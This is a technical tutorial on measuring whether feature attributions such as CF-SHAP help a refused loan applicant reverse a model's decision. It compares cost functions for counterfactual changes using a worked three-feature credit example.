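# How to measure whether a feature attribution helps a person reverse an adverse model decision

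## What is being scored: the decision, the explanation and the way back

A feature attribution divides a single output of a predictive model among the model's inputs, giving each input a number. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, the attribution might assign most of the rejection to the applicant's card debt, a bit less to their income, and very little to how long they have held an account. Someone who receives these numbers may well want to use them to get the decision changed, but it isn't obvious that they would help.

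*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2022) proposes a measure of feature attributions called counterfactual-ability. Roughly, it is based on the change that would turn a refusal into an approval with the least effort, if the refused person acted on the attribution. The less effort that change takes, the better the attribution scores.

### Two questions a refused person can ask

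The factor that counted most against an applicant is sometimes, but not always, one they can change. An old bankruptcy, for example, may count most heavily even though nothing can now alter it. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) separated three things an explanation might do for a person: help them understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, or show them what to change to get a different result next time. They proposed counterfactual explanations, such as telling a refused loan applicant who earns £30,000 that the bank would have granted the loan had they earned £45,000.

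*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) similarly distinguishes counterfactuals from the "principal reasons" that US credit law requires lenders to give. Principal reasons work more like a justification. As a matter of fair procedure, they show the person which factors dominated the decision, and these tend to be extreme deficiencies. Counterfactuals identify near misses, which are easier to fix, but someone who receives only a counterfactual may never learn that another factor weighed far more heavily.

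The two questions can have different answers even when the person is free to change everything. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives a model with a single input, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where a high score is good and the population's inputs follow a standard normal distribution. The average score is 0 and a person at $x = 1$ scores 2, so their one input gets an attribution of +2. This suggests that being above average on $x$ helped them. But if they took that as advice to increase $x$, their score would fall, because the score peaks at $x = 1$.

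Albini and colleagues argue for using attributions even when the lender could provide a counterfactual. They say a single counterfactual offers only one route, which may not suit the person, while a large and varied set of them is a lot to take in. An attribution is short and leaves the person some choice. In *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023) also point out that a counterfactual shows which features to modify but doesn't rank them, whereas an attribution gives each feature a number.

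### The model, the threshold and one applicant

Write $x$ for the person's inputs, a list of $m$ numbers. The model $f$ turns $x$ into one number, the output $f(x)$. The lender compares that output with a threshold $t$, and the decision $F$ is

$$F(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(x) > t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

By the convention of the 2022 paper, $F(x) = 1$ is the adverse decision and $t$ is 0. So a high output is bad news, and a positive attribution means that a feature pushed towards refusal. (Anyone used to credit scores, where high is good, has to flip the sign.)

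Now take an invented lender whose model uses three features: income, card utilisation (the share of the card limit that the applicant has used) and account age. The model works on quantiles, meaning the person's position in the population ranking on each feature, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top:

- q(income) = (income − 15,000) / 50,000, with income in pounds
- q(utilisation) = utilisation
- q(age) = years / 20

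These formulas amount to assuming that incomes spread evenly between £15,000 and £65,000, utilisation between 0 and 100%, and account ages between 0 and 20 years. No real population looks like that, but it keeps the arithmetic doable by hand. The risk score is

$$f = 0.4\,q(\text{utilisation}) - 0.5\,q(\text{income}) - 0.2\,q(\text{age}) - 0.01$$

and the lender refuses anyone whose score is above 0.

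The applicant earns £30,000, uses 80% of their card limit and has a four-year-old account, which gives quantiles of 0.30 for income, 0.80 for utilisation and 0.20 for account age. Their score is 0.32 − 0.15 − 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.12, and the lender turns them down.

A counterfactual for this applicant is a changed version $x'$ of their inputs that does get the loan, so that $F(x') = 0$. Most definitions add further requirements. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026), for instance, lists realistic values, few and small changes, and changes only to features that the person can feasibly modify. Even this tiny model has plenty of candidates. With everything else fixed, the score falls to exactly 0, which is enough for approval, if the applicant has an income of £42,000, cuts utilisation to 50%, or waits until the account is 16 years old.

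Recourse is the person's ability to get the favourable decision by changing their own features. A valid counterfactual that takes twelve years to reach is poor recourse, so the score has to reflect how burdensome the change is as well as whether a way back exists.

### Shapley values and background data

The attributions that the 2022 paper compares are all Shapley values, a device from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used SHAP method on it, with the features as players and the model's output as the payoff. For a set $N$ of $m$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

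$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $S$ is a group of features already present, $v(S)$ is the model's output when only those features are present, and the bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ is added. The fraction weights each change so that the sum equals the average over every order in which the features could be added. If the applicant's features are added one at a time in random order, the Shapley value of utilisation is the average change in the output when utilisation is added.

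The awkward part is $v(S)$, because a model with three inputs can't run on two. Something has to stand in for the absent features, and the usual solution is to borrow values from other people:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\bigl[f(x_S, z_{N \setminus S})\bigr].$$

We keep the applicant's own values for the features in $S$, take the remaining values from a reference person $z$, run the model, and average the result over all the reference people in the background data $D$.

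Suppose the background data are the whole population, so that the mean quantile of every feature is 0.5. With none of the applicant's features present, the average output is 0.20 − 0.25 − 0.10 − 0.01 = −0.16. Put in the applicant's utilisation and the average rises to −0.04, a jump of 0.12. Or put in income first, which gives −0.06, and then utilisation, which gives 0.06. The jump for utilisation is 0.12 again. In a linear model each feature adds its own separate term, so the order of arrival makes no difference, and the long formula collapses to

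$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mu_i),$$

the feature's weight times the gap between the applicant's value and the background mean. Kumar and colleagues derive this line by line for independent features. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) contains a shorter proof, which starts from conditional expectations and then replaces them with plain means, a step that also holds when the features are independent.

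Real features are seldom independent, so attributions can depend on how the missing values are filled in. The interventional approach, used in the formula for $v(S)$ above, draws them from background people regardless of the applicant's present features. The observational approach draws them only from people who match the applicant on those features. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) illustrates the difference with a toy hiring model that accepts every man and ignores everything else, in a made-up population where all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, the interventional approach gives 0.10 to being male and 0 to lifting, while the observational approach gives 0.05 to each, even though the model never uses lifting.

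An attribution that puts part of the blame on a feature the model doesn't use misleads someone who plans to act on it, because changing that feature can't change the model's output. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, tested this on loan data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set up to ten of them to the population mean, one after another in rank order. The predicted log odds of default fell much further when the ranking came from interventional values. Setting features to the mean only roughly approximates what a borrower would do, but the experiment does judge an attribution by what happens when somebody follows it. Albini and colleagues use interventional values throughout.

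### Two backgrounds, two lists

The Shapley formula doesn't specify whom to include in the background data. Merrick and Taly treat that choice as part of the question. In their view, an attribution explains why a model gave one output rather than another, and the background data determine the output used for comparison. They took a LendingClub applicant whom their model rejected with a default score of 0.28 and explained the score twice. When the background data included all applicants, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00. When it included only accepted applicants, their attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution both times (0.10 and 0.11), so the first explanation was right about the main factor, but a reader would have concluded from it that credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio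 had nothing to do with the rejection.

The same choice appears in the 1985 official commentary on the US credit regulation. As Barocas and colleagues note, the commentary suggests two methods for finding the principal reasons for an adverse decision. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark.

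Both comparisons are easy to run for the applicant with the £30,000 income. Suppose the nearby accepted applicants (people with similar profiles who got the loan) have mean quantiles of 0.50 for income, 0.70 for utilisation and 0.25 for account age. The weights are −0.5 for income, 0.4 for utilisation and −0.2 for account age.

| Feature | Applicant's quantile | Population mean | Attribution against the population | Mean of nearby accepted applicants | Attribution against nearby accepted applicants |
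|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Income | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Account age | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Sum | | | 0.28 | | 0.15 |

The top feature changes with the comparison group. Compared with the general population, the applicant's most damaging trait is heavy card use. But similar people who got loans also use their cards heavily, and they differ from the applicant mainly in earning more.

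Shapley values always add up to the person's output minus the average output of the background data, so their sum can be checked against the gap the person has to close. This applicant scores 0.12 and needs to bring the score down by 0.12 to get the loan. When the background is the population, which averages −0.16, the attributions sum to 0.12 − (−0.16) = 0.28, more than twice that gap. When it is the nearby accepted applicants, who average −0.03, they sum to 0.15, which is close to the gap. Albini and colleagues observe more generally that the nearer the background points lie to the threshold, the better the sum of the attributions approximates the person's distance from it.

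Counterfactual SHAP, or CF-SHAP, uses counterfactuals for the person whose decision is being explained as its background data, so each applicant gets their own background. In the main experiments, this background was the 100 training points nearest to the person among those with the opposite prediction. The rationale is that a refused applicant learns more from a comparison with similar people who succeeded than from one with, say, long-standing home owners with very different finances.

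CF-SHAP also has a second part. A Shapley value measures how much a feature moved the output, not which way the person should now move the feature. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives an example with the model $g(x) = x_1 - x_2^2$, where high scores are good and the person has $x_2 = 4$. If the population's values of $x_2$ are spread evenly from 2 to 5, the mean of $x_2^2$ is 13 and the person's second feature gets a Shapley value of 13 − 16 = −3. If the values are spread evenly from 2 to 8, the mean is 28 and the same feature gets +12. In both cases, the person would raise their score by lowering $x_2$ a little.

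So CF-SHAP comes with a direction sign for each feature (the 2022 paper's term is "derived trend"):

$$\tau_i = \operatorname{sgn}\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}[z_i] - x_i\bigr).$$

The sign is +1 if the person's value is below the mean of their counterfactuals, −1 if it is above, and 0 if they are equal. For the loan applicant, the signs are +1 for income, −1 for utilisation and +1 for account age, which correspond to earning more, using less of the card's limit and keeping the account open.

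In practice the background is a sample, and a small one can reorder the list by chance. In the comparison with the population, utilisation leads income by only 0.12 to 0.10. If the sampled people had a mean utilisation of 0.56 instead of 0.50, utilisation would drop to 0.096, below income. With 100 people drawn from an even spread, a miss of that size is about two standard errors, which is uncommon but not extraordinary. The list can vary much more with more complicated models. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran the same estimator twice on the same neural network for the same refused applicant in a German credit dataset. The first run's top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. The second run's were savings, checking account status and credit history, with no overlap. Any score for an attribution is subject to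 this variation, because it applies to one particular list.

### The score

Let $\phi$ be the attribution, $\tau$ the direction signs and $x$ the refused person's inputs. Albini and colleagues define counterfactual-ability as

$$CF(x, \phi, \tau) = -c(x, x'), \qquad x' = \underset{\substack{x' \in A(x,\phi,\tau) \\ F(x') \neq F(x)}}{\arg\inf}\; c(x, x').$$

The cost function $c(x, x')$ measures the burden on the person of moving from $x$ to $x'$. The action rule $A$ is an assumption about how people respond to an attribution. Given the person, the attribution and the signs, it returns the action set $A(x, \phi, \tau)$, which contains all the changed inputs that the person would consider. The condition $F(x') \neq F(x)$ excludes every change that leaves the refusal in place, and "arg inf" selects the lowest-cost point that remains, called the induced counterfactual. The minus sign makes higher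 scores better, so −0.2 beats −0.5, and no score can exceed 0. If no point in the action set reverses the decision, the score is minus infinity.

The attribution enters the formula only through $A$. If a person ignores the explanation and considers every possible change, their action set is the entire input space, and the induced counterfactual is the one that takes the least effort overall. Every attribution then gets the same score. Scores can differ only if the person uses the attribution to narrow down the changes they try.

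A larger action set can only improve the score or leave it unchanged, but that isn't really a reason to choose a generous action rule. The formula assumes that the person finds the lowest-cost successful change in the set, and someone with no access to the model can't search a large set for it. Albini and colleagues acknowledge this, and they don't claim to have solved how to predict what people do with explanations. They offer a framework that leaves $c$ and $A$ to be specified.

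Both slots matter for the applicant with the two lists. If they act only on the top feature, they would cut their card utilisation from 80% to 50% using the comparison with the population, or find another £12,000 a year using CF-SHAP. Either change would get them the loan. Which list served them better depends on how thirty percentage points of a card limit compare with £12,000 of income, and the formula can't be used to decide that until someone chooses $c$.

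## Choosing how to measure the cost of a change

The applicant can get the loan by earning £12,000 more, by using 30 percentage points less of their card limit, or by waiting until their account is 12 years older. Scoring an attribution requires a cost for each option, meaning a number for how burdensome it is. The definition of counterfactual-ability requires only that this number isn't negative. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) adds two conditions that are hard to dispute: the cost should be zero when nothing changes, and a larger change to a feature shouldn't have a lower cost than a smaller one. Many functions meet both conditions but assign different costs to this applicant's options.

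### Raw units

The plainest candidate is Euclidean distance, which Albini and colleagues mention as a "trivial example" of a cost function:

$$c(x, x') = \sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}.$$

Using the raw size of a change as its cost assumes that one unit of any feature is as hard to change as one unit of any other. If income is in pounds, utilisation in percentage points and account age in years, the £12,000 raise costs 12,000, the 30-point cut in utilisation costs 30 and the twelve-year wait costs 12. The raise appears by far the hardest change and the wait the easiest. If income is recorded in thousands of pounds instead, the raise costs 12 and appears easier than cutting utilisation, although the applicant's circumstances are the same.

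The result is even less sensible if the applicant can combine changes. With income in pounds again, the nearest approved point by Euclidean distance requires them to wait about ten years and four months, cut utilisation by about four points, and earn an extra penny a year. One pound moves the risk score by 0.00001 and one year moves it by 0.01, so almost all of the change is in years.

Wachter and colleagues found the same problem with real data. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, undergraduate grade-point average (GPA) and score on the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. Then they searched for the smallest change that would bring a student's prediction to the average. For a student with a GPA of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3, the nearest counterfactual under unscaled Euclidean distance had a GPA of 8.4, about twice the usual US maximum,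 and an LSAT score of 20.6. This absurd change in GPA counted as small because GPAs cover a much narrower range than exam scores.

### Dividing by the spread

The usual repair is to divide each change by how much the feature varies in the population. With $\sigma_i$ for the standard deviation of feature $i$, the standardised distance is

$$c(x, x') = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{x'_i - x_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2}.$$

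(The formula printed by Wachter and colleagues divides the squared difference by $\sigma_i$ instead of $\sigma_i^2$. This is probably a slip, because switching from pounds to pence would then multiply the income term by 100.) With their scaling, the student's counterfactual became a GPA of 2.9 and an LSAT score of 34.1, which is at least possible.

The distance they recommend uses the median absolute deviation, or MAD. To get it, find the feature's median, measure how far each person is from that median, and take the median of those distances. Then

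$$c(x, x') = \sum_i \frac{|x'_i - x_i|}{\text{MAD}_i}.$$

Under this distance, the student's GPA stayed at 2.7 and only the LSAT score changed, to 34.9. Adding up absolute changes (the L1 norm) instead of squaring them typically changes fewer features, which makes the advice shorter.

The other reason for using the MAD is that outliers affect it much less than they affect the standard deviation. In the loan example's evenly spread population, the standard deviation of income is £14,434 and the MAD is £12,500, so the £12,000 raise costs 0.83 standard deviations or 0.96 MADs. If one person in a hundred earned £1 million instead, the standard deviation would rise to about £96,600 and the cost of the same raise would fall to 0.12 standard deviations, even though the raise would be no easier for the applicant to get. The MAD would barely change, and the raise would cost 0.95 MADs.

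But the MAD is zero whenever more than half of the population shares one value, as can easily happen with investment income. Implementations can't divide by zero, so they substitute another number. *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026) uses a unit specified for the feature or, if there isn't one, a millionth. With a millionth, a change of 1 counts as a change of a million. The paper notes that some features can therefore contribute very large distances, particularly on Adult, a dataset for predicting people's incomes.

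Both kinds of scaling treat a feature as easy for one person to change if it varies a lot between people, which is sometimes backwards. Account ages vary widely because people opened their accounts at different times, and nobody can speed theirs up. Part of Wachter and colleagues' argument for the L1 norm concerns data errors rather than effort. They point out that people can use counterfactuals to check their records for mistakes, and that the L1 norm corresponds to a sensible statistical model of independent errors. That seems a decent argument about data errors, but it has no bearing on how hard it is to earn more. They call their distance a first choice that people should refine for the task at hand.

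### Quantile shift

Quantile shift measures each change in quantiles, the scale that the lender's model already uses. Write $Q_i(x_i)$ for the share of the population whose value on feature $i$ is no higher than $x_i$. Albini and colleagues use two versions:

$$c_{L1}(x, x') = \sum_i |Q_i(x'_i) - Q_i(x_i)|, \qquad c_{L2}(x, x') = \sqrt{\sum_i \bigl(Q_i(x'_i) - Q_i(x_i)\bigr)^2}.$$

The applicant's three changes have costs of 0.24 for income, 0.30 for utilisation and 0.60 for account age, whether the lender records income in pounds, pence or thousands of pounds. Taking the logarithm of income first wouldn't change these costs either, because it doesn't change anyone's rank. If one in a hundred people in the population is a millionaire, the cost of the raise falls only from 0.24 to 0.238.

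Ustun and colleagues explicitly assume that a one-percentile move is equally difficult in every feature. They suggest that someone who knows the field could relax this assumption by rating how hard each feature is to change relative to a baseline feature.

Each of the applicant's changes involves a single feature, so the L1 and L2 costs are equal. They differ when a change involves several features. Suppose the applicant raises income and lowers utilisation by the same amount $s$. They need $0.5s + 0.4s = 0.12$, which gives $s = 0.133$, or £6,667 more income and 13.3 points less utilisation. The L1 cost is 0.133 + 0.133 = 0.267, and the L2 cost is √(0.133² + 0.133²) = 0.189. Raising income alone costs 0.24 under both, so changing both features costs more than raising income alone under L1 but less under L2.

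For a linear model this is a general pattern. Let $g$ be the gap that the person has to close (0.12 here) and $w$ the model's weights on the quantiles. If no feature hits the end of its range, the lowest possible costs are

$$\min c_{L1} = \frac{g}{\max_i |w_i|} = 0.24, \qquad \min c_{L2} = \frac{g}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}} = 0.179.$$

Under L1, changing only the feature with the largest weight, which here is income, is always optimal. Under L2, the optimal change alters every feature in proportion to its weight, which here means £6,667 more income, 10.7 points less utilisation and about 13 months of waiting.

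The more realistic norm depends on how effort adds up. L1 fits a person whose changes all draw on one budget of time or money, and for whom the tenth step uses as much of it as the first. L2 fits someone who finds small changes almost effortless and large ones disproportionately hard. Neither norm accounts for the common case where a change takes a fixed amount of effort regardless of its size. For example, looking for a new job takes about the same effort whether it pays £2,000 more or £12,000 more.

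Albini and colleagues repeated their comparison of attributions under both norms and found the results robust. This check is useful but narrow. Both costs use the quantile scale, so comparing them can't reveal a problem with using ranks, and the two norms give the same cost when the person changes only one feature.

### What a rank leaves out

A distance in ranks doesn't measure the money, time or effort a change takes. For income, how far it departs from the amount of money depends on where people cluster. In a population where half of all people earn between £29,000 and £31,000 and a quarter earn between £31,000 and £81,000, evenly spread within each band, a raise of £500 inside the lower band moves someone past an eighth of the population. Inside the upper band, the same move takes a raise of £25,000. Both raises are a distance of 0.125 in ranks. For a person who already has the highest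 income in the data, a raise of any size is a distance of zero, because their rank is already 1.

When a feature has few distinct values, the cost of a change can depend heavily on whether $Q$ counts people exactly at a value. Suppose that 80% of people have no missed payments, 15% have one and 5% have two. If $Q$ is the share of people at or below a value, going from one missed payment to none has a cost of 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15. If $Q$ is the share strictly below it, the same change has a cost of 0.80 − 0 = 0.80, more than five times as much. Papers rarely discuss this choice at length.

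The cost also depends on the comparison population. Albini and colleagues rank people against the training data. Suppose the lender keeps its model but calculates the cost by ranking the applicant against its own customers, whose incomes run evenly from £15,000 to £45,000. The cost of the £12,000 raise then goes up from 0.24 to 0.40, which is higher than the 0.30 for the cut in utilisation.

Quantile shift also ignores how long a change takes. It assigns twelve years of account age a cost of 0.60, twice that of the cut in utilisation. An applicant with savings could pay down their card this month, but a four-year-old account will take twelve years to become sixteen years old, whatever the applicant spends or does. The cost is also the same in both directions, so making the account four years younger, which is impossible, costs the same 0.20 as keeping it open for four more years. This symmetry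 comes from taking absolute differences, and the general definition doesn't require it.

Finally, the features may be linked. If a raise lets the applicant pay off some of the card, their utilisation falls without any separate effort, but a cost summed over features counts both changes. Albini and colleagues acknowledge that their costs assume the person changes each feature directly, and leave causal links to future work. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) assigns a cost to the action a person takes but not to its consequences. This requires a causal model of the features, and few lenders will have a reliable one.

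### Largest shifts and steeper costs

Ustun and colleagues propose two further costs based on percentiles, for two different jobs. To audit a model they use the maximum percentile shift:

$$c(x, x') = \max_i |Q_i(x'_i) - Q_i(x_i)|.$$

The largest percentile shift is easy to interpret as a cost. If the lowest cost of getting approved is 0.25, every successful change moves some feature by at least 25 percentiles. One audit compared a credit model trained on data without anyone under 35 with a model trained on everybody. The median cost for young adults was 0.66 under the first model and 0.14 under the second. However, this measure ignores all but the largest shift, so moving ten features by 0.20 each has the same cost as moving one by 0.20. For the loan applicant, the lowest-cost option requires changing all three features at once, by 0.109 each.

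To build lists of suggestions for refused people, they use the total log-percentile shift:

$$c(x, x') = \sum_i \log\left(\frac{1 - Q_i(x'_i)}{1 - Q_i(x_i)}\right).$$

The log version is meant to reflect that moving up gets harder near the top percentiles. Under plain quantile shift, going from the 50th to the 55th percentile costs 0.05, and so does going from the 90th to the 95th. Under the log version, the first move gives log(0.45/0.50) = −0.105 and the second gives log(0.05/0.10) = −0.693. Both values are negative, which can't be right for a cost and conflicts with Ustun and colleagues' own conditions. Taking absolute values fixes this, and the move near the top then costs 6.6 times as much as the move in the middle. Halving the share of people above you always costs 0.693, whether you move from the 50th percentile to the 75th or from the 90th to the 95th.

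That shape suits features a person wants to raise. For one they want to lower, like card utilisation, it is the wrong way round: going from the 10th percentile to the 5th costs only 0.054, even though there is hardly any utilisation left to cut. Salazar, Denton and Salleb-Aouissi (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Support Vector Machine Models*, add a mirror-image term and absolute values:

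$$c(x, x') = \sum_i \left|\log\frac{1 - Q_i(x'_i)}{1 - Q_i(x_i)}\right| + \left|\log\frac{Q_i(x'_i)}{Q_i(x_i)}\right|.$$

Now moving from 50 to 55 costs 0.20, while moving from 90 to 95 or from 10 to 5 costs 0.75. Salazar and colleagues also say that moving from 90 to 95 costs more than moving from 90 to 80, which is meant to discourage pushing people towards the extremes. Under their formula, however, moving from 90 to 80 costs slightly more, at 0.81. The claim holds for steps of equal size, since moving from 90 to 85 costs 0.46.

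Whether it is harder to move near the ends of a ranking depends on the feature. Greater difficulty there seems plausible for income but is less obvious for a debt, where the last £500 is no harder to repay than the first. Both papers assume a higher cost at the ends without measuring it.

The table shows each function's values for the applicant's three single changes and for the even split between income and utilisation. The numbers are comparable only within a row.

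| Cost function | +£12,000 income | −30 points utilisation | +12 years account age | +£6,667 and −13.3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, income in pounds | 12,000 | 30 | 12 | 6,667 |
| Euclidean, income in thousands of pounds | 12 | 30 | 12 | 14.9 |
| Standardised distance | 0.83 | 1.04 | 2.08 | 0.65 |
| L1 weighted by MAD | 0.96 | 1.20 | 2.40 | 1.07 |
| Quantile shift, L1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.267 |
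| Quantile shift, L2 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.189 |
| Maximum percentile shift | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.133 |
| Log-percentile shift, absolute values | 0.42 | 0.92 | 1.39 | 0.72 |
| Symmetric log-percentile shift | 1.01 | 1.39 | 2.77 | 1.27 |

Every cost function except the raw distances ranks the single changes in the same order. This agreement is only weakly reassuring, because in an evenly spread population the standard deviation, the MAD and the quantile scale are all proportional to each other, so rankings based on them can differ little. The even split has the lowest cost under the standardised distance, L2 quantile shift and maximum percentile shift. Under all the scaled costs that add up separate changes, it has the second-lowest cost, after the raise.

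The choice of measure can change which method ranks best. Salazar and colleagues compared six ways of generating counterfactuals for patients whom a model had classed as at risk of diabetes. A variant of their method that changes few features came fifth by maximum percentile shift, with an average of 65 percentiles against 39 for the best method. The same variant came first by symmetric log-percentile shift, at 2.95 against 4.42 for the runner-up.

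### Costs for one person

All of these functions give the same price to everyone who makes the same change from the same starting point. Budde and colleagues replace that with a weighted sum,

$$c_u(x, x') = \sum_{i \in A_u} w_{u,i}\, c_i(x_i, x'_i),$$

where $A_u$ is the set of features that person $u$ is able to act on, $w_{u,i}$ is how hard they find feature $i$, and $c_i$ is any cost for a single feature, such as its quantile shift. They propose asking people to rank or rate the features before computing any advice.

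For the loan applicant, which list is better depends on how the features are weighted. With equal weights, acting on the top feature alone costs 0.24 with the CF-SHAP list (income) and 0.30 with the other (utilisation), so the CF-SHAP list is better. But if the applicant has savings that make a quantile of utilisation only half as hard to change as a quantile of income, cutting utilisation costs 0.15 and the other list is better. The two lists are equal when the weight on utilisation is 0.24/0.30 = 0.8 times the weight on income.

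Weights can't express a limit on how far a person can change a feature, so such a limit has to be a constraint. Budde and colleagues describe someone who finds it easy to raise their income, but only by 10%. For this applicant, a 10% raise means an income of £33,000. That lowers the risk score from 0.12 to 0.09, but the application is still refused, however small the weight on income. Salazar and colleagues give an infinite weight to features that a person can't change at all. In the counterfactual-ability formula, this has the same effect as removing changes to those features from the action set.

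### What recent benchmarks measure

Despite the case for quantiles, the large benchmarks of 2026 mostly use simpler distances. *Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) evaluates 27 methods for generating recourse. It rescales every numerical feature to run from 0 at its minimum to 1 at its maximum, gives each category its own column of zeros and ones, and reports the mean Euclidean distance and the number of features changed. In the loan example, this rescaling is identical to taking quantiles because the population is evenly spread. In general it is much more fragile, because the range depends on the two most extreme people. A single person earning £1 million would cut the cost of the £12,000 raise from 0.24 to 0.012. Categories are also treated oddly, since switching from one to another changes two columns by 1 each, a distance of 1.41, while going from the lowest income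 in the data to the highest is a distance of only 1.

In their results, the choice of norm changes which of two methods looks better. On a credit dataset with a linear model, the method of Wachter and colleagues had the lowest mean Euclidean distance of any method, 0.128, but changed 7.7 features on average. A method called CoGS changed exactly one feature, at a distance of 0.331. Both methods always reversed the decision. A refused borrower might well prefer one larger change to nearly eight small ones, and choosing by Euclidean distance alone would then give them the wrong method.

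Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) benchmark 14 methods on 18 datasets in *CEL*. They also rescale by the range and use Euclidean distance for numbers. For mixed data, they combine this distance with a count of changed categories, weighted by the number of features of each kind. They complain that studies define their metrics differently, which makes the rankings of methods unstable.

Recent papers use different measures. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) divides absolute changes by the standard deviation and adds 1 for each changed category. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) still uses the MAD for numbers, with a separate distance for categories, and *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) includes a plain L1 distance among the metrics it compares with people's judgements.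 In *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, Cavus and Yardimci (2026) study credit scoring with Gower's distance, which averages the range-scaled changes in numbers and the mismatches in categories. They describe it as reflecting "physical or financial effort". For the loan applicant it would give 0.08, 0.10 and 0.20, which are the L1 quantile shifts divided by three and measure money or effort no better than those shifts did.

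*When Bits Break Recourse* (2026), which is about storing a model's numbers at lower precision without spoiling the recourse it offers, does better by repeating its main comparison under a weighted L1 cost, a weighted L2 cost and a mixture of the two. On the Adult data, one of its error measures falls by about half under all three costs (from 0.121 to 0.061 under L1, for example, and from 0.103 to 0.055 under L2), so the improvement doesn't depend on the norm. Like the check by Albini and colleagues, though, this doesn't test a different idea of what makes a feature hard to change.

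### Picking a cost and reporting it

If someone can estimate the money or time each change would take, that estimate is the best cost function, because it measures the burden directly. Such estimates are usually unavailable, and L1 quantile shift is then a reasonable default, provided that the analyst first rules out changes the person can't make. It doesn't depend on units, outliers hardly affect it, and its main assumption, that a quantile shift of a given size is equally hard everywhere, is easy to state and to relax with weights. Using L2 instead requires a reason to think that small steps are disproportionately easy, and using a log-percentile shift requires a reason to think that moving is hard near the ends of the ranking. Maximum percentile shift is better kept for audits that aim to show that reversing a model's decision requires at least one drastic change.

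Anyone who reports a score should state which population the quantiles come from, how ties were handled, and which norm and weights were used. They should also repeat the comparison with at least one cost on a different scale, such as the L1 distance weighted by MAD, because changing only the norm tests too little. The most informative extra number is probably the break-even weight, which is 0.8 for the loan applicant's two lists. That weight isn't enough to judge either list better, because we know nothing about the applicant's savings or job prospects.

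## Choosing which changes the person considers

A cost function measures how hard a change is to make, but it doesn't determine which changes the applicant will try. An attribution only partly determines this. The first entry in the applicant's CF-SHAP list is income, at 0.10, which is a share of the risk score, not an amount of money. The applicant can't tell from it how much more they need to earn or, without a direction sign, whether they need to earn more or less.

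Guessing the missing parts can go wrong even when the list names a useful feature. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, trained a model made of many small decision trees on Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset of borrowers. One refused person was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at a utilisation between 65.1% and 67.7%, or anywhere below 50.4%, so cutting to 66% would have worked but cutting further to 55% would not. Another person had a monthly income of 4,100 and would have got the loan through a change in income only if it fell by at least 581, which few people would guess from seeing "monthly income" in a refusal letter.

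Scoring an attribution requires an assumption, called the action rule, about how a person uses the list to choose changes. The rule must make the changes they consider depend on the attribution. If the applicant considered every possible change, they would choose the £12,000 raise whichever list they received, and both lists would score −0.24.

### From a ranked list to a line of changes

Albini and colleagues assume that the person moves each feature only in the direction its sign indicates. They also assume that the person changes only features with positive attributions, which are the ones that count against the person.

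People may plausibly follow that second restriction, but it can rule out good options. For example, another applicant to the same lender might have an income at the 60th percentile, while nearby accepted applicants average the 50th. The applicant's attribution for income is −0.5 × (0.60 − 0.50) = −0.05, so they don't try to change their income. Yet the model gives income the largest weight, so raising it further would lower their risk score more per percentile than any other change.

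With CF-SHAP, the person always has at least one feature to change under this rule. The attributions add up to the person's output minus the average output of their counterfactuals. This sum is positive because the person's output is above the threshold and none of the counterfactuals' outputs are, so at least one attribution must be positive. This isn't guaranteed when the background is the whole population. If a lender refuses most people, someone who narrowly misses approval can have a below-average risk score, and all their attributions can be negative, which leaves them with nothing to change.

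The person changes only the top $k$ of the remaining features. This matches lenders' practice of sending short lists of reasons, but the choice of $k$ is arbitrary and can raise or lower the score.

The last assumption concerns how the person divides their effort among those $k$ features. Albini and colleagues consider two possibilities: in proportion to the attributions, or at random. Both lead to a set of changes of the form

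$$Q_i(x'_i) = Q_i(x_i) + \lambda\, s_i\, d_i, \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

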